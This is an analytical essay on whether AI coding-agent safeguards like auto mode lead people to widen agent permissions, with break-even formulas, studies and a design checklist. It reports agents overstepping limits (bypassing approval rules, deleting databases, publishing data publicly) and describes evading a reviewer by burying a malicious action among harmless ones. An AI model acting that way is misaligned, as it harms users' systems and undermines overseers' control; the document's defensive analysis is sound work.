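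In some of the incidents, access widened without anyone changing a setting. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In other cases, people stopped supervising an agent while it still seemed to be working well.

Later accidents raise the same questions. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation from September 2026 that Claude Code destroyed a developer's files. To tell whether a safeguard contributed to the loss, an investigator would need to know which permission mode was on, what the developer had allowed before, and whether she would have given the agent that job without the safeguard. Even an accurate count of such accidents would be hard to interpret because agent use is growing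 quickly.

The way Anthropic introduced the new default allows a better test. Individual and Team plans got it on 14 August, while Enterprise customers could still choose whether to turn it on. Cohen and Einav used a similar difference in timing between states to study seat belt laws. Anthropic could compare changes in permissions among Team customers after 14 August with changes among Enterprise customers over the same weeks. A better model released in that period would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to distort the result.

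Suppose that, over two months, the average Team customer connected 20% more services to its agents and the average Enterprise customer connected 12% more. The eight-percentage-point difference would be a first estimate of the new default's effect, while the 20% alone would greatly overstate it. The comparison should include everyone on a Team plan, even people who turned auto mode off.

The estimate could still be wrong. Enterprise customers tend to be larger and may have stricter administrators, so their use of agents might have grown more slowly anyway. Records from before August would show whether the two groups had been changing at the same rate. Some Enterprise customers had already turned auto mode on, which would make its effect look smaller. The comparison became much less useful once Enterprise customers also got the new default, so the best records are from the weeks between the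 two rollouts.

A company that hasn't yet adopted a safeguard can create a similar comparison by giving it to randomly chosen teams a month or two before the rest. It should keep the records suggested earlier for a trial of developers' beliefs, and also record which allow rules are in force, how many sessions run at once and how often people still ask for a plan.

If the first teams use bypass mode less and don't connect anything new, the prompts were probably the main cause of wide permissions. If they use bypass mode less but also connect more services and leave more work running overnight, the safeguard has narrowed some permissions and widened others. The company would then have to work out how much harm each change prevents or adds, because a simple count would give read access to a calendar the same weight as the right to delete customer records.

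## Calculating whether wider permissions cancel the protection

Once a company knows how much exposure grew, it can weigh that growth against the safeguard's better catch rate. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = dangerous attempts × miss rate × damage per miss

A dangerous attempt is an action that would do harm if nothing stopped it. If a company's agents make 100 dangerous attempts a year, the reviewer misses 11% of them, and the damage from each miss takes five hours to repair, the company should expect to lose 55 hours a year.

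Road-safety researchers use a formula of the same form. In *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, Nilsson (2004) calculated expected injuries by multiplying the amount of traffic, accidents per unit of traffic, and injuries per accident. He stressed that all three can change at once and noted that researchers seldom investigate how safety measures affect the amount of traffic. For agents, exposure combines the equivalents of the first and last factors, attempts and damage, while vendors' tests measure only the equivalent of accidents per unit of traffic.

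### The break-even point

Suppose a safeguard causes exposure to rise k-fold. Only the rise it caused counts, so if exposure tripled but would have grown by half anyway, k is 2. Expected harm before and after is then:

before = attempts × old miss rate × damage

after = k × attempts × new miss rate × damage

Attempts and damage appear in both lines and cancel out, so the two are equal when:

k = old miss rate ÷ new miss rate

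In Anthropic's tester study, people missed 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116. Exposure could therefore rise 7.8-fold (910 ÷ 116) before auto mode missed as many dangerous commands as people did. The table starts from 100 dangerous attempts a year, of which reviewers like the testers would miss 86, and assumes that the damage per miss stays the same.

| Rise in exposure | Dangerous attempts | Missed by auto mode | Change in harm | f |
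|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 11 | 87% less | 0 |
| Twofold | 200 | 22 | 75% less | −0.15 |
| Fourfold | 400 | 44 | 49% less | −0.44 |
| 7.8-fold | 780 | 86 | None | −1 |
| Tenfold | 1,000 | 110 | 27% more | −1.3 |

A shortcut for the last column is f = −(k − 1) ÷ (break-even − 1). Here, each increase in exposure equal to the original amount cancels about 15% of the expected benefit. If exposure grew by 25%, as pull requests did among auto mode's users, f would be only −0.04.

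Attempts can rise sharply without an equally large rise in work. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 ordinary tasks that didn't require overreaching. The model Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, but in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a program that makes the agent ask before continuing. The programs differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole 25-fold gap.

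Vaguer requests can also increase overreach. On a smaller set of 76 tasks, Qu and colleagues removed a passage stating what the user had authorised, and Sonnet 4.6's rate of overreach in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. If a programmer who trusted her safeguard became that much vaguer, her exposure would rise fourfold without any change to her settings. A fourfold rise is probably an extreme case, because the researchers chose those tasks by hand. With another model, the effect was 17 percentage points on these tasks but under three on a more varied set.

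### Other starting points

The break-even point depends heavily on how the person worked before.

| Before the switch | Old miss rate | New miss rate | Break-even exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, answered as the testers did | 86% | 11% | 7.8 times the old level |
| Bypass mode | 100% | 11% | 9.1 times |
| Careful review that catches 90% | 10% | 11% | 0.9 times |
| Ordinary prompts, using auto mode's miss rate for real overreach | 86% | 17% | 5.1 times |

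The careful reviewer's break-even point is below one, so the switch increases harm by about 10% even if she delegates nothing more. She would have to reduce her exposure to keep harm at its old level. This increase can be missed in a company-wide average. If half of the dangerous attempts by a company's agents used to run in bypass mode and half went to careful reviewers, the company's break-even point would be five times its old exposure, even though the careful reviewers would be worse off from the start.

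Evans's f is confusing in her case. Because the expected safety change is negative, a positive f means additional harm, and doubling her exposure would give an f of about +11. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans separated changes expected to reduce safety from those expected to improve it, because discussing them together made the language awkward. It is simpler to say that her expected harm would be 2.2 times what it was.

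Reviewers this careful may be uncommon, even where mistakes matter most. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a team reviews carefully just because its work is critical.

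A person's miss rate also varies. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so sending people more actions to check can make an agent less safe. The testers caught less as their sessions went on, but this moves the break-even point only from 7.5 to 8.6. Fatigue matters more for someone who starts out careful. If she catches 90% when fresh and 60% when tired, her break-even point rises from 0.9 to 3.6. The company should measure her miss rate at the number of prompts she normally faces.

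The last row of the table is less reliable than the first, because it mixes two datasets, and nobody knows how many of the real cases of overreach the testers would have missed. The sampling error in the 17% alone would put the break-even point anywhere between 2.9 and 9.6.

Comparisons with bypass mode avoid this problem because that mode's miss rate is 100% on any set of actions. On harder tasks, though, even a small increase in exposure may cancel the benefit of leaving bypass mode. At the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous requests, someone who left it could increase her exposure by only 23% before losing that benefit.

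The tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues give similarly small margins, though their figures also include cases where an agent got round a block by trying something else. Harm fell from 19.7% to 14.8% of tasks, so a user could run a third more tasks of the same kind before total harm returned to its earlier level. Where a tool hid the harm, the rate fell from 71.6% to 62.7%, which allows only 14% more tasks. With Caper, the researchers' own reviewer, which tries each command in an isolated copy first, the rates fell to 6.7% and 7.8%. Someone switching from bypass mode to Caper could therefore run 2.9 times as many tasks of the first kind, or 9.2 times as many of the second, for the same total harm.

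### When each miss costs more

Wider permissions can increase the damage per miss as well as the number of attempts. The increases multiply, so the company breaks even when:

rise in attempts × rise in damage per miss = old miss rate ÷ new miss rate

Suppose a programmer's agent can reach only her team's code, where a mistake takes two hours to repair on average. She then connects it to the production database, and the average rises to ten hours. Each miss now takes five times as long to repair, so attempts can rise only 1.6-fold (7.8 ÷ 5) before the gain from the tester study disappears. With the 17% miss rate, any noticeable rise would cancel the gain.

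If she gave the agent 60% more work, a company that tracked only the number of jobs might conclude that she was far below the 7.8-fold limit when she had reached it. Someone who delegated five times as many jobs but kept the agent away from important systems would still be safer than before.

### What the calculation leaves out

Misses tend to cluster, so applying one average miss rate to additional attempts is reliable only if they resemble the old ones. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier sometimes read too much into vague requests or took approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe a standard clean-up command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart, and if it approves one it will probably approve the other.

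Suppose that of 100 dangerous attempts, 90 are obvious and ten are ambiguous clean-ups. The reviewer misses 3% of the obvious ones and 83% of the ambiguous ones, so its overall miss rate is 11%, as in the tester study. The programmer then gives the agent more clean-ups, which add 90 ambiguous dangerous attempts. The total has risen only 1.9-fold, to 190, but the reviewer now misses about 86, as many as people missed before the safeguard. If its miss rate had stayed at 11%, cancelling the benefit would have taken a 7.8-fold rise.

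The remedy is to calculate expected harm separately for each kind of action and add the results. Engineers at fuel depots and chemical plants make a similar calculation, multiplying how often something goes wrong by the chance that each protection fails. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) shows why the calculation needs to include every cause. In its example of overfilling a petrol tank, planning for only the worst of five causes would require an extra protection that fails no more than once in 60 times, while adding up all five lowers that limit to about once in 220.

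The same example shows how one fault can disable two protections. If the tank's level gauge sticks, the alarm that relies on it fails too, so Chambers doesn't count that alarm as a protection when the gauge is the cause. Similarly, an employer may be wrong to count the safeguard and the user as separate protections, because a user who relies on the safeguard is likely to miss the same things. Multiplying their miss rates would then underestimate the harm.

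A shared safeguard can also fail for many users at once. Suppose an attacker's web page prompts ten developers' agents to try the same harmful command. If each developer reviews independently and misses 10% of such commands, on average one will approve it, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If they share an automatic reviewer that misses 11% and always judges this command the same way, there is an 11% chance that all ten agents run it. The average number of misses is almost the same, but ten failures on one day may overwhelm the staff repairing them.

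Even when the formula is correct, few companies have enough data to estimate rare catastrophes. In the database example, the average could be ten hours because 499 misses in 500 still take two hours to repair and the other takes 4,000. A team with 50 misses a year would have about a 90% chance of seeing no 4,000-hour repairs in a year, and if it saw none, it would conclude that the damage hadn't changed.

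Such losses do occur. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with a backup stored on the same volume. In an average, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000 hours counts the same as a certain loss of 100 hours, though only the first could put a company out of business. A company may therefore also want to limit the largest loss it could suffer, whatever the average.

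The formula also omits the value of the extra work. At ten times the old exposure, total harm is 27% higher than under the testers' review, but if the agents also complete ten times as many jobs, harm per job is 87% lower, which the company might reasonably accept. Staying below the break-even point doesn't make extra delegation worthwhile, however. If a safeguard has cut expected harm to 55 hours a year, doubling exposure adds another 55. The additional jobs should be worth more than those 55 hours, even though the company would still be much safer than before the safeguard.

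### The figures to collect

A team needs the following figures for each main kind of action, such as deleting data, sending it outside the company or changing a live system:

- **Dangerous attempts, with and without the safeguard.** Dividing the number of correct blocks by the tested catch rate gives an estimate. If the reviewer correctly blocked 89 deletions and catches 89% of bad ones, there were about 100 attempts. The figure without the safeguard has to come from a comparable group that doesn't have it yet.
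- **The old miss rate.** This should reflect how people really worked, including the share of dangerous attempts that ran in bypass mode or under a broad allow rule.
- **The new miss rate.** The team should test it on the same actions as the old one, including planted dangerous commands.
- **Damage per miss.** The team should record this in hours or money, including time lost by colleagues and customers.
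- **The value of the extra work.** This means jobs that people would not have given the agent without the safeguard, minus the time they spend checking and correcting the results.

A team has to check which blocks were correct before using them to count dangerous attempts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones. At the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in March, the reviewer would wrongly block about 40 of the harmless actions and correctly block about eight of the dangerous ones. If the team treated every block as a dangerous attempt, it would count about 48 attempts instead of ten, and might mistake an increase in ordinary work for an increase in risk.

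The team can also use blocked actions to estimate damage, by working out how much harm each would have done. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and Anthropic says auto mode stopped it. No loss appears in the accident records, but the attempt shows what could be exposed if auto mode missed a similar action. Anthropic's severity scale runs from 0, for a fully reversible local change, to 10, for irreversible harm to the whole company. It can help sort such cases, but its scores can't replace hours or money in the formula, because an action scored 10 may do thousands of times as much damage as one scored 5.

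Most of these figures will be uncertain, so the team should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic value for each. If the answer changes when the miss rate goes from 11% to 17%, better tests of the reviewer would help most. If it changes only when the team assumes that one miss in 500 destroys a database, the team should first find out which agents can reach that database.

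## Designing a safeguard that does not invite wider permissions

With a better reviewer, a team's exposure can grow further before it cancels out the reviewer's benefit. Whether exposure grows depends on the rest of the design: who can widen permissions, what users see, when the agent asks them questions, how they stay in practice, and how much damage one mistake can do.

### Keep the reviewer separate from the permissions

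A company can turn on automatic review without changing the agent's permissions, which is how OpenAI designed Auto-review to work. If the company also connects its agents to the production database that week, nobody can later tell which change affected the accident rate. People may also treat the connection as part of the upgrade, so nobody has to justify it.

Widening an agent's permissions should be a separate decision, made by a named person for a specific job, with an expiry date. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points to sudo, a Unix program that gives an ordinary user extra rights for one task only. The programmer who wants old branches removed from the server could let her agent delete them only until the end of the day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to the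 agent's lasting identity, and requiring new authorisation for anything outside that task.

Expiry dates address only part of the problem. *CreepScope* (2026), a method for measuring excess access, distinguishes access that an agent keeps after its last use from access that it never needed. An expiry date removes the first kind but only limits how long the agent has the second. Unneeded access matters because agents often use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

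Software could instead work out the permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies settled for giving people access by role because nobody could adjust it for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and supply only the passwords the task needs. The agent can't misuse a password it never received, however capable it is. But an instruction like "clean up old branches" is as ambiguous to this program as to a reviewer, so the program might supply the server password by mistake.

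The main objection to expiry dates is that they bring back interruptions. Developers who must renew ten permissions every morning will soon do it without reading, and some will return to bypass mode. Routine work therefore needs permanent but narrow permissions. OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox boundary if they are reviewing too many mundane actions, for example by allowing the command that runs a project's tests rather than every Python command. Short expiry dates can then be kept for risky access. If people renew nearly all of these permissions within seconds, or renew ones they haven't used, they are clicking through the renewal prompts without considering them.

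### Decide what users should see

Under Hedlund's visibility condition, people are less likely to compensate for protection they don't notice, so a designer can at least leave out shield icons and running totals of blocked actions. But users will still notice the missing prompts, and they need to know what the reviewer doesn't cover. For example, a programmer must know that auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder to decide sensibly when to check those edits.

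*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that shows the developer more about riskier actions. It takes low-risk actions silently and lists them in a summary at the end of the session. For medium-risk actions, it also prints a short line about each one. It waits for the developer's approval only before the riskiest actions. A line such as "deleted six branches on the server" gives her something to check without claiming anything about how safe she is.

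Regular reports on how well the reviewer performs could help developers trust it more realistically. A report that it stopped 37 dangerous actions this month would mostly reassure them. If the report adds that the reviewer missed three of the 20 server deletions planted as a test, a developer can see which actions to check and better judge whether a check is worth two minutes. Even that could reassure someone who had expected worse. The report should give the kind of action and the miss rate but not the exact commands, which would help anyone trying to get past the reviewer.

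The company can check whether the display is too reassuring by asking developers what share of dangerous actions they think the reviewer stops. If their average guess is 98% but the reviewer stopped only 83% in the company's tests, the display needs to change.

### Ask rarely and about larger matters

A cautious designer might pass every doubtful action to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which Emre Turan published in June 2026, uses a model to argue that this can let more danger through. In the model, a guard scores each action for risk, allows those below a threshold and passes the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of actions exceeds a set capacity, and then tires:

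chance of catching a dangerous action = 100% − 2% × (actions reviewed beyond capacity), but never below 20%

Turan applied this to 125 actions and varied the share that the guard passed on.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to pass on | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
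| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan checked the guard's risk scores, which came from fixed rules and a language model, against labels that one person had assigned by hand. The tiring reviewer was simulated, and Turan assumed its fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so some harm from asking too often was built into the simulation. Turan also used language models to imitate three kinds of reviewer, and their ratings of which actions were risky agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one rated 45 safe.

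Once someone has measured the guard's mistakes and the reviewer's fatigue, a designer could use Turan's model to weigh one against the other. The figures of 64% and 72% are not targets for a real product, because two thirds of the actions in the model needed approval or blocking, and the guard could not block anything itself. In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, by contrast, Codex stopped to ask the user about three actions in 10,000.

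It also suggests that an attacker could exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the simulated guard passed on 88% of routine actions for review, an attack buried among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard passed on 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

The few questions the agent still asks should concern plans and irreversible steps, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. Developers seem to want this too. Of the 21 developers Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

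Approving a plan protects people only if the agent keeps to it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers worked hard on drafting plans with their agents and then assumed the agents would follow them. Many also relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, but such tests won't reveal that the agent deleted a colleague's branch. The safeguard should therefore treat an approved plan as a limit and ask again before any risky step outside it. It should also describe that step fully, because people who have thought about permissions beforehand may still answer carelessly. Yan's participants who wrote their own rules still approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

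Some agents use a developer's earlier answers to learn when to ask for approval. In Hedwig, five approvals of changes to one file make the agent less likely to check in about that file in future sessions. This saves time if the developer reviewed the changes carefully, but if she approved them by reflex, the agent gains permissions that nobody decided to grant. Hedwig lets developers revoke what it has learned, though they have to notice the problem first. A safer version would tighten the rules automatically after a refusal and require an explicit decision to loosen them.

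If developers decide very quickly, or approve planted steps that contradict the plan, this suggests that the safeguard prompts them too often or explains too little. If they keep finding actions in the session summary that they would have refused, it prompts them too rarely.

### Keep people in practice with planted tests

Asking people less often also gives them less practice at spotting mistakes, and warning them that the reviewer is imperfect may not make up for the lost practice. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

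In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it), presumably because the first group had learned from the earlier miss. The groups were small, but the first difference was too large to be explained by chance.

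The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the groups did not differ. Manzey, Bahner and a colleague had earlier run the reverse experiment, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Developers who have practised spotting bad deletions may therefore be no better at noticing that an agent has sent data to the wrong place.

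Airports have used planted tests for years, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection inserts a recorded image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who did well on them were more likely to stop people the airport had sent to smuggle in prohibited items. But the screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than of the projected images, so test scores overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

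Planted tests may also improve detection directly, by making threats seem less rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which screeners found more banned objects when a set of X-rays contained many of them, and still did better when the objects became rare again. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, planted examples raised the share of real targets they found from 69% to 74% without increasing false alarms. In another, students looked for two letters but saw planted examples of only one, and they got no better at finding the other.

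Other evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used a simulated screening task to compare two people reading each image with one person who also saw many planted tumours. Planting tumours led people to find more of the real ones but also to report more that weren't there, and it did not convincingly improve their ability to tell the difference. In software, that might still be worthwhile where a false alarm wastes a minute and a miss wastes a week.

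Unrealistic tests are a further problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated that removing the one type of flaw that made threats easier to spot would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

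A software team could plant a false entry in an agent's list of completed actions, such as a deletion that never happened of a colleague's branch, and tell the developer straight away whether she has caught it. The tests should cover every kind of action the team worries about. They can measure a team's performance, but measuring an individual's would take too long. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests per screener to tell strong screeners from weak ones with even modest reliability. At two tests a month, that would take over four years.

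Developers may also start to assume that a real problem is just another test. They should report everything the same way, and someone should immediately confirm which reports are real. If scores rise on familiar tests but not on new kinds of test, people have learned to recognise the familiar ones.

### Limit the damage from each mistake

The most dependable protections work even if the agent, the reviewer and the user all make the same mistake. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026), the company's administrators decide which network addresses Codex may contact and require it to stay in its sandbox. Codex needs approval to reach unfamiliar addresses and can't contact banned ones. Users can't override these requirements.

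Hedwig turns a rule such as "never write to files under config/prod/" into a check that runs outside the model, so neither a persuasive agent nor a tired programmer can override it. This makes the rule firmer than a refusal from Codex's reviewer, which can refuse an action even after the user has approved it but is still a model interpreting a policy. Prohibitions like this suit the few actions that an agent should never take, such as deleting backups or publishing customer records.

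Making an action reversible can reduce harm as much as improving the reviewer. Suppose agents wrongly delete 11 branches a year and each takes five hours to repair, for a total of 55 hours. If the server instead keeps deleted branches for 30 days and someone can restore one in 15 minutes, the total falls below three hours. Wrong deletions would have to increase 20-fold to bring it back to 55. The agent must not be able to purge the kept branches, and this approach doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as publishing a secret.

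These limits may encourage people to delegate more. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. But a firm boundary keeps the damage from each mistake within known limits. Giving a sandboxed agent twice as much work therefore roughly doubles the expected harm, whereas connecting the agent to a new database might multiply it many times over.

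Strict limits can also push people into workarounds. If the agent's access is too narrow, an engineer who urgently needs to repair a live system may paste an administrator's password into the conversation. The company should therefore provide an emergency procedure in which a person carries out the prohibited step instead of the agent. It would be a sign that the limits provide little protection in practice if the list of permanent exceptions kept growing, passwords appeared in conversations, or nobody could restore a backup in a drill.

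### A checklist for a team of 50 developers

Suppose a company has 50 developers in ten groups of five. It randomly chooses five groups to get the safeguard now, while the other five wait 12 weeks. Both halves keep the same sandbox and the same prohibitions. Before launch, the company should:

- record four weeks of each developer's permissions and delegated work, including the systems her agent can reach, dormant allow rules, expiry dates and use of bypass mode
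- test the developers and the automatic reviewer on the same 100 planted commands, two per developer, together with some harmless ones
- plant false entries in lists of completed actions to see how many the developers notice
- restore a deleted branch and a copy of the database, and time both
- write down which results will lead it to narrow permissions, before anyone has results to defend.

Existing logs can supply much of this. Codex, for example, can export users' requests, approval decisions, the results of actions and the network connections it allowed or refused. In the waiting groups, the reviewer can judge actions and record its decisions without blocking anything. The company can then estimate dangerous attempts the same way for both halves.

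In this invented example, the developers let through 75 of the 100 planted commands, counting any that an allow rule or bypass mode would have run automatically. The reviewer let through 15, so the break-even point is five times the old exposure. The table shows the later results for each half of the team.

| | Before launch | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems per agent, with safeguard | 4.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
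| Systems per agent, waiting | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous attempts a month, with safeguard | 20 | 24 | 45 |
| Dangerous attempts a month, waiting | 20 | 21 | 25 |
| Repair time per miss, with safeguard | 5 hours | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| Repair time per miss, waiting | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Planted entries noticed, with safeguard | 60% | 55% | 30% |
| Planted entries noticed, waiting | 60% | 60% | 58% |

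At week four, the half with the safeguard makes 1.14 times as many dangerous attempts as the half still waiting for it, and each miss does the same damage on average in both halves, so nearly all the expected benefit remains. The company should use this first check to correct obvious problems, such as forgotten allow rules or an unexpected number of false blocks, because four weeks is too short to show how confidence builds.

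By week 12, there are 1.8 times as many attempts as in the waiting half and each miss takes 2.4 times as long to repair, so exposure is 4.3 times as high. The safeguard still does slightly more good than harm, but f is about −0.83, so changed behaviour has cancelled most of the benefit. If the longer repairs come from agents that developers have connected to the production database, removing that access would bring f back to about −0.2, even if developers kept delegating the extra work.

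With so few attempts, the true ratio of attempts could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.9 through chance alone, and the range is wider if mistakes cluster within groups. The company can count permissions much more precisely, so it should act on those counts without waiting for a clear rise in harm. It should also compare each developer with her own earlier records, because Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. An average of six connected systems per developer can hide one person who has connected her agent to 20.

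The company could agree on these responses in advance:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One mistake could cause a loss the company can't absorb, such as destroying a database and its backup | Remove the access the same day, whatever the averages show |
| f falls below −0.5 for any kind of action | Withdraw the permissions that added most to exposure, starting with those that raise the damage per miss |
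| Developers notice less than half as many planted entries as the waiting half | Give no new permissions for irreversible actions, and require a person to approve each of those actions until detection recovers |
| Nobody has used a permission for 30 days | Let it expire |
| A new version of the reviewer misses more of the planted commands | Recalculate the break-even point and suspend recent extensions until the result is clear |

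The −0.5 threshold is a judgement about how much of the benefit the company will trade for extra work. The company could accept a lower value if the additional jobs are worth more than the harm they add, provided no single mistake could ruin it. In the example, f is well below −0.5 by week 12, so the company would withdraw the permissions that made repairs take longer, even though the sum still slightly favours the safeguard. The share of planted entries noticed, at 30% against 58%, is just above the level at which the company would also require a person to approve irreversible actions.
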